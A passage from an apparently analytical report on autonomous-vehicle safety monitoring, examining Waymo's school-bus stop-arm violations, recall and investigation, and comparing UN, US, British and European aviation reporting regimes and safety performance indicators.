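Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to the August release, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The cars had a long-standing feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on.

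Neither part was obviously dangerous alone, which makes this kind of fault hard to foresee. Engineers searching the argument in the York style might have found it by asking what could make a stopped car move again. They could then have listed every feature able to override the stop and retested those features whenever the prediction software changed.

The violations could bring cars very close to children. In Atlanta on 22 September, a Waymo car approached a bus from a side street and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students getting off, and past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation of the incident on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). In Austin, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to the Austin Independent School District's letter to Waymo, *Continuing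 Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025).

#### Detection and the first fix

Waymo's internal monitoring partly worked. It detected the first violation, and in October engineers found the cause while analysing a rise in the rate at which cars passed buses with the stop arm out. The company then released the fix outside its normal schedule, but did not finish installing it until eight weeks after the first known violation. According to NHTSA, Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week, so the fleet covered some 16 million miles in that time, though a growing share of its cars had the fix towards the end.

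The district relied on a separate source, video from cameras on its buses. An assistant chief told FOX 7 Austin that district police found the violations by reviewing the video, and that bus drivers had reported nothing (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*).

The 19 violations are the total since the school year began in August. Five of them came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo assured the district that updates were in place. Installation began that same day, so some of the cars in those five violations may still have had the old software.

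The citation counts suggest that the fault described in the recall was not the only one. The district's police had cited Waymo 20 times by 1 December, according to FOX Business in *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. Nine days later, Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November. At least eight of the Austin citations therefore had another cause, or Waymo had not yet linked them to this fault.

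The district asked Waymo to stop driving between 5:20 and 9:30 a.m. and between 3 and 7 p.m. until it had a better fix. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy recommend this kind of temporary restriction when a claim has failed and nobody has a rebuttal. The head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district's police said Waymo refused.

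#### A second way for the claim to fail

The district's total was 24 in mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. That is five more than on 20 November, or about one per school week allowing for holidays, compared with 1.5 a week before. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

One of the new violations had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigation agency NTSB, describes the incident on 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms without hitting anyone.

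The November fix could not have prevented this, because it changed how the software weighed blocking the bus against staying still. The claim that the car stays stopped also depends on whether remote assistants answer correctly. To monitor this, Waymo could set a limit on the error rate and have a second person review a sample of answers. A safer design could also require two people to agree before a car passes anything that might be a school bus.

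Five other vehicles passed the same bus during the stop, so human drivers break this rule too. Waymo's safety board considered data on how often they do so before deciding on the recall. The comparison with human drivers is relevant to whether Waymo's cars make the road more dangerous, but it can't justify a claim that the cars stay stopped.

#### The recall query

The query opened in November 2026 covers 2,895 vehicles. It will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. NHTSA stated that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix, as Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The same article counts six violations in Atlanta. The total number of incidents is not public,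 according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

If most of the incidents came after the fix, that would trip the fourth meta-SPI in the table above, but the fix could still have had an effect. The faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix was complete, while the period afterwards could include most of a school year. Suppose there were 30 incidents in those nine weeks and 40 in the next 30 school weeks. Then 57% of the incidents came after the fix, although the weekly rate fell from 3.3 to 1.3. A change in fleet size would also affect the comparison.

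Waymo replied that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, as St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. This is compatible with NHTSA's statement if most of the later incidents happened between mid-November and March, in which case further changes during the winter may have solved the problem.

But citations are an incomplete measure of violations. Schools close in summer, and a district without cameras on its buses may never learn that a car passed one. NHTSA's definition in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) goes beyond citations to include any allegation that a car passed a bus whose stop arm was out or just starting to extend.

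#### Violations beside crash rates

When Waymo announced the recall, it said its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). According to the recall filing, the fault caused no collisions, and the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus.

The crash rate is a lagging indicator for the general claim that Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. The violations are a leading indicator for the narrower claim about school buses. That claim can be false even if the general one is true.

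The crash rate would also be slow to reveal a danger of this kind. Austin and Atlanta together reported about 30 violations. If one such pass in 100 injured a child, 30 passes would cause an expected 0.3 injuries, too few to show up among tens of millions of miles. Even if none of the 30 passes led to a collision, the true probability of a collision per pass could be as high as about 10%.

A better indicator would be the rate of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered one. With those figures, the agency could calculate violations per 1,000 encounters for each software version, before and after 17 November 2025. It could also separate the passes that the software made on its own from those that a remote assistant approved, since the two need different fixes.

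## What regulators require after deployment

NHTSA had to ask Waymo how often its cars encountered a stopped school bus, because the agency's standing order on crash reports doesn't collect such figures. Some regulators' routine reporting rules cover only crashes, while others also cover earlier warning signs. How much of this information the public can see also varies from place to place.

### The UN rules

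The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted two texts on automated driving in June 2026. The texts have matching technical requirements but belong to separate treaties because countries control vehicle safety differently. In Europe and Japan, an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator intervenes if a defect appears.

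Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty whose parties recognise one another's approvals. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) treaty notice of 30 July gives the parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. It then binds every party that has neither objected nor given notice that it won't apply the rules from that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month, which doesn't match the treaty notice.

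Twelve parties to a 1998 treaty, including the United States, China and Canada, established Global Technical Regulation No. 26 on 24 June, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules. The regulation has no direct legal force. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party should start its own process to adopt all or part of the text, and has to explain in writing if it finds that it can't. China has said that its national rules build on the draft but add more detailed provisions.

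UNECE lists cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles as covered by Regulation No. 185. The list has no category for pavement robots like the one in Tallinn.

The rules require an automated vehicle to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) sets out the main duties in the January draft. The manufacturer has to:

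- run a safety management system, a set of company procedures that covers the vehicle's whole life, and submit it to audits;
- present a safety case which shows that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk;
- monitor vehicles in service and report "critical" and "significant" occurrences;
- fit each vehicle with a system that records safety-relevant data.

The audit examines the company more than the vehicle. For the shuttle, an auditor might ask who reads the alarms about weakening brakes, how soon they must respond, and who has the authority to ground the fleet.

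The EU already has a narrower regime of this kind. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, and manufacturers report to the approval authorities on how those vehicles perform in use.

### Which occurrences a manufacturer has to report

What must be reported depends largely on what counts as an occurrence. A guidance document explains the UN rules without adding obligations. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which summarises the papers that governments and industry bodies submitted during drafting, the guidance includes templates for short-term and periodic reports and advice on safety performance indicators, confidentiality and publication.

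Some reporting thresholds depend on the event data recorder, a device that saves a few seconds of data when it detects a likely crash. Two industry associations, OICA for vehicle manufacturers and CLEPA for suppliers, warned that several of the recorder's triggers are unreliable signs of a crash in heavy vehicles. The sudden deceleration trigger, for example, is too sensitive, because a lorry could set it off by braking hard without hitting anything.

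Manufacturers must also report when a vehicle fails to reach a mitigated risk condition, the UN's term for a minimal risk condition. In April, SAE International, an engineering standards body, pointed out that the UN text does not require a report when the vehicle stops in an unsafe place or when a conflict with other traffic occurs on the way to the stop, according to the summary of its paper in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). On that reading, a car that stops in a live freeway lane at night has reached the required condition, and the manufacturer need not report the stop unless something else, such as a collision, makes it reportable.

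Performance problems are reportable if they pose an unreasonable risk, and the drafters disagreed about how to word this. SAE wanted a problem to qualify only after an analysis of its frequency and severity. A later proposal on UNECE's server would delete a reference to reductions in safety margins. Without that reference, a manufacturer could more easily conclude that it has nothing to report when the shuttle's brakes wear, because the safety margin shrinks before any incident occurs.

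Manufacturers also have to report maintenance and repair problems. One example, from another proposal on the UNECE server, is a workshop that ignores the manufacturer's repair instructions. This resembles the check on workshop changes that Hawkins and Ryan Conmy derived from the safety case.

The working party sent the guidance to the World Forum in November 2026, but several questions remain open. In September, Britain asked what a manufacturer must record and report after a vehicle reaches its mitigated risk condition, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Britain also listed requirements without a matching assessment and assessments without a matching requirement. Japan raised a problem with "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does the whole driving task. Investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its root cause, in which case the report would lack its most useful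 information.

### Crash reports in the United States

The main US reporting duty comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021 and last amended in April 2025. It applies to 106 named companies. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the current version, which covers crashes on public roads where the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

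| Type of crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a strike on a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | within 5 days | within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | within 5 days | no report for this alone |
| Other property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle struck something | by the 15th of the next month | no report |

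The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash from any source, including a news story or an unverified complaint. The order treats a vehicle as involved if it contributed to the crash, even if it didn't touch anything. For example, a driverless car is involved if it brakes so abruptly that two vehicles behind it collide.

But the order requires a report only if there is a physical impact somewhere, so a Waymo car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone doesn't trigger one. NHTSA declined to add near misses or successful automatic interventions because of the extra work for companies, and because it wants to concentrate on the kinds of report that have most often informed its investigations.

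The order provides early warning, after which the agency can use stronger powers. The agency can open a defect investigation and demand data, as it did in the Tesla and Waymo cases, and it can seek a recall. Manufacturers have a separate duty to report any safety defect they find, whether or not it has caused a crash. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that, in another case this year, Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway driving after its cars entered construction zones at speed.

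### US rulemaking in 2026

In May 2026, NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve the order's reporting requirements for three more years. It also plans a rule that would turn the order into a permanent regulation.

A second planned rule would define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests to measure them. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, wants objective standards that let a manufacturer "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies, and he aims to finish before the end of President Trump's term. This is almost the opposite of the UN approach, which emphasises the safety case. A test is easier to enforce than a judgement about a safety case. But Waymo's school-bus fault arrived in a software update, so a behavioural test would have caught it only if the company had repeated the test for that release.

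The agency is loosening other requirements. According to Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), it has proposed to drop the brake pedal mandate for vehicles that no human will ever drive, and it has withdrawn its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme to evaluate automated vehicles.

It is also updating its guidance for developers. The possible chapters include safety management systems, safety cases, data reporting and safety monitoring after deployment. These are much the same subjects as in the UN rules, but the guidance will be voluntary. The comment period runs until July 2027.

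### Monitoring in Great Britain

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the British government to monitor how well authorised self-driving vehicles perform and to publish reports on the results. Performance is measured against a statement of safety principles, which must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle has a company responsible for how it drives, and withholding or falsifying safety information is a crime. In 2025 the government planned to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027.

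The transport research company TRL had already worked out for the government how such monitoring could function. Perren, Reed and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, argue that collision statistics alone would not be enough, because early fleets drive too few miles. They propose collecting four kinds of event:

- collisions;
- near misses;
- traffic violations that affect safety, such as running a red light;
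- violations that mainly obstruct other road users.

To turn events into an indicator, the company removes false positives, groups the remaining events by conditions that affect risk, and divides each group's count by its exposure, such as distance driven. In an invented example, the shuttle's software flags 60 near misses in 100,000 km, and reviewers reject 20 of them as false positives. The fleet drove 20,000 km of that distance at night, when 25 of the remaining 40 near misses happened. The indicator is then 12.5 near misses per 10,000 km by night and about 1.9 by day, compared with 4 for day and night combined.

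The regulator would develop the thresholds with the approval authority, after consulting manufacturers. It would compare each indicator with human driving in similar conditions and with the fleet's own past results. Different uses and operating conditions may need different targets. Perren and colleagues leave the overall level of safety to ministers because how much risk the public will accept is a political question.

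The data for comparison with human drivers is incomplete because police records contain collisions but few near misses. Perren and colleagues therefore suggest recording ordinary drivers with cameras and sensors. They also concede that nobody yet knows how closely the leading indicators track real risk, and that nobody can know this before deployment. They want data collection to start early so that the regulator can drop indicators that turn out not to be predictive.

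Average safety can also improve while one group of road users faces more risk. The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report led to the Act, recommended that automated vehicles should not be more dangerous for one group of road users than for another. Suppose that, over the same distance, human drivers injure ten vehicle occupants and two pedestrians, while automated vehicles injure five occupants and three pedestrians. Total injuries fall by a third, but pedestrians are worse off, which the regulator would notice only if it measured the groups separately.

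### Machine learning in aircraft

European aviation law already requires the holder of a design approval to investigate the cause of a deficiency, even if no accident has occurred. The holder must report the findings and any planned correction to the national authority and to EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency.

EASA made further proposals for machine learning in a 2024 concept paper. The system should monitor whether its inputs stay within the range and the distribution for which developers have demonstrated its performance, and alert its users if they don't. Checking the distribution can reveal problems that checking the range misses. For example, a runway camera may stay within its permitted light levels on every flight but see far more landings at dusk than its training data contained. Applicants should also decide before approval which data the aircraft must record for continued safety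 assessment. In November 2025, the agency began consulting on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

### How the regimes compare

| Regime | Does it keep safety apart from service performance? | Does it count precursors? | Who sees the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules | yes, in reports of occurrences | some, such as a failed fallback | authorities; the guidance deals with publication |
| US crash order | yes; it collects no service data, not even mileage | no | anyone, in monthly releases with redactions |
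| TRL's proposal for Britain | yes, with a separate category for obstruction | near misses and violations | the regulator sees each company's results, the public sees totals |
| European aviation | yes | yes, as deficiencies | authorities |

None of these regimes lets a company offset a safety failure with completed trips. Obstruction is harder to classify. A driverless car that blocks a fire engine has failed at its job and endangered someone, but the US order doesn't require a report unless there is an impact. Morrison called such interference unacceptable in July and planned to meet developers about it. TRL's obstruction category would at least count these events. The UN rules also forbid unreasonable disruption of traffic, and Britain proposed guidance clarifying that a car may join a motorway even if others have to slow down for it.

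Evidence for using precursors is growing. In October 2026, the European Commission told the UN group about a test on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a US study that recorded ordinary drivers. Given one random crash and one random stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead ranked the crash as riskier 88% of the time (an area under the curve of 0.883). Time to collision did so 83% of the time (0.832). These results support collecting both measures, but they come from human drivers. Because crashes are so rare, a threshold on either measure would also flag many harmless moments.

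Of the four jurisdictions, the United States is the most open about individual crashes. Britain could become the most informative about precursors to crashes, such as near misses, but under TRL's proposal the public could learn only that near misses had risen across all automated vehicles that year, not which company was responsible.

### Criticisms and replies

All these regimes depend on companies to report their own failures. When some commenters asked NHTSA for independent verification, the agency replied that this would delay the reports, which it wants while the evidence is fresh, and that it checks them against police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. Those checks work best for crashes that outsiders notice. They wouldn't help much when Tesla has difficulty identifying its own crashes in poor visibility, because a minor collision may leave no public trace. Mandatory reports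 are still clearly worth having despite their flaws, and Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls them essential to the agency's work.

Definitions vary even within NHTSA. If a driver-assistance system disengages 20 seconds before a serious crash, the crash falls within the 30-second window in the agency's general order but outside the 15-second window in its July letter to Tesla. The agency says 30 seconds is enough to cover the handover to a driver and any confusion about who is in control, and that changing the window would make trends harder to compare. Its 2025 amendments have already made trends harder to compare, because the new damage threshold removed some minor crashes from the count.

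The meaning of "safety performance indicator" also varies. UL 4600 requires each indicator to have a threshold and a claim in the safety case. Perren and colleagues use the term for any processed safety statistic, and the Commission uses it for any metric used to monitor safety in operation. Under these two broader definitions, a manufacturer could send a regulator a long list of indicators without saying which claim would fail if one of them got worse.

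Redaction limits what outsiders can learn from the US reports. Tesla, for example, withheld its account of the two fatal freeway crashes in October 2025. NHTSA says the law forbids it to release confidential business information, but that it has restricted what companies may claim as confidential and will keep reviewing those claims. Researchers can still count crashes by company and severity, but without the company's account they often can't tell whether the automation caused a crash.

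The lack of exposure data is the most serious gap, because it prevents even simple comparisons. Suppose one company files 30 crash reports and another files 60. If the first drove 10 million miles and the second 40 million, the second has half the crash rate. NHTSA says, fairly, that the order was never meant to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that the agency can request mileage during an investigation. But with only crash counts, the agency may investigate a large fleet with a low crash rate before a small one with a high rate. Fleet operators already know how far their vehicles have driven, so reporting a monthly total would take little effort.

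Manufacturers object more to the volume of data than to reporting itself. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a US industry group, asked for five business days instead of five calendar days, but NHTSA refused. In *Shaping the standard* (2026), CLEPA welcomes the UN rules but warns that excessive data storage would raise cloud costs and complicate vehicle design. This objection is reasonable when applied to keeping every camera frame, but much weaker when applied to a count of near misses, a total of miles driven, or a log of the times a monitor intervened.
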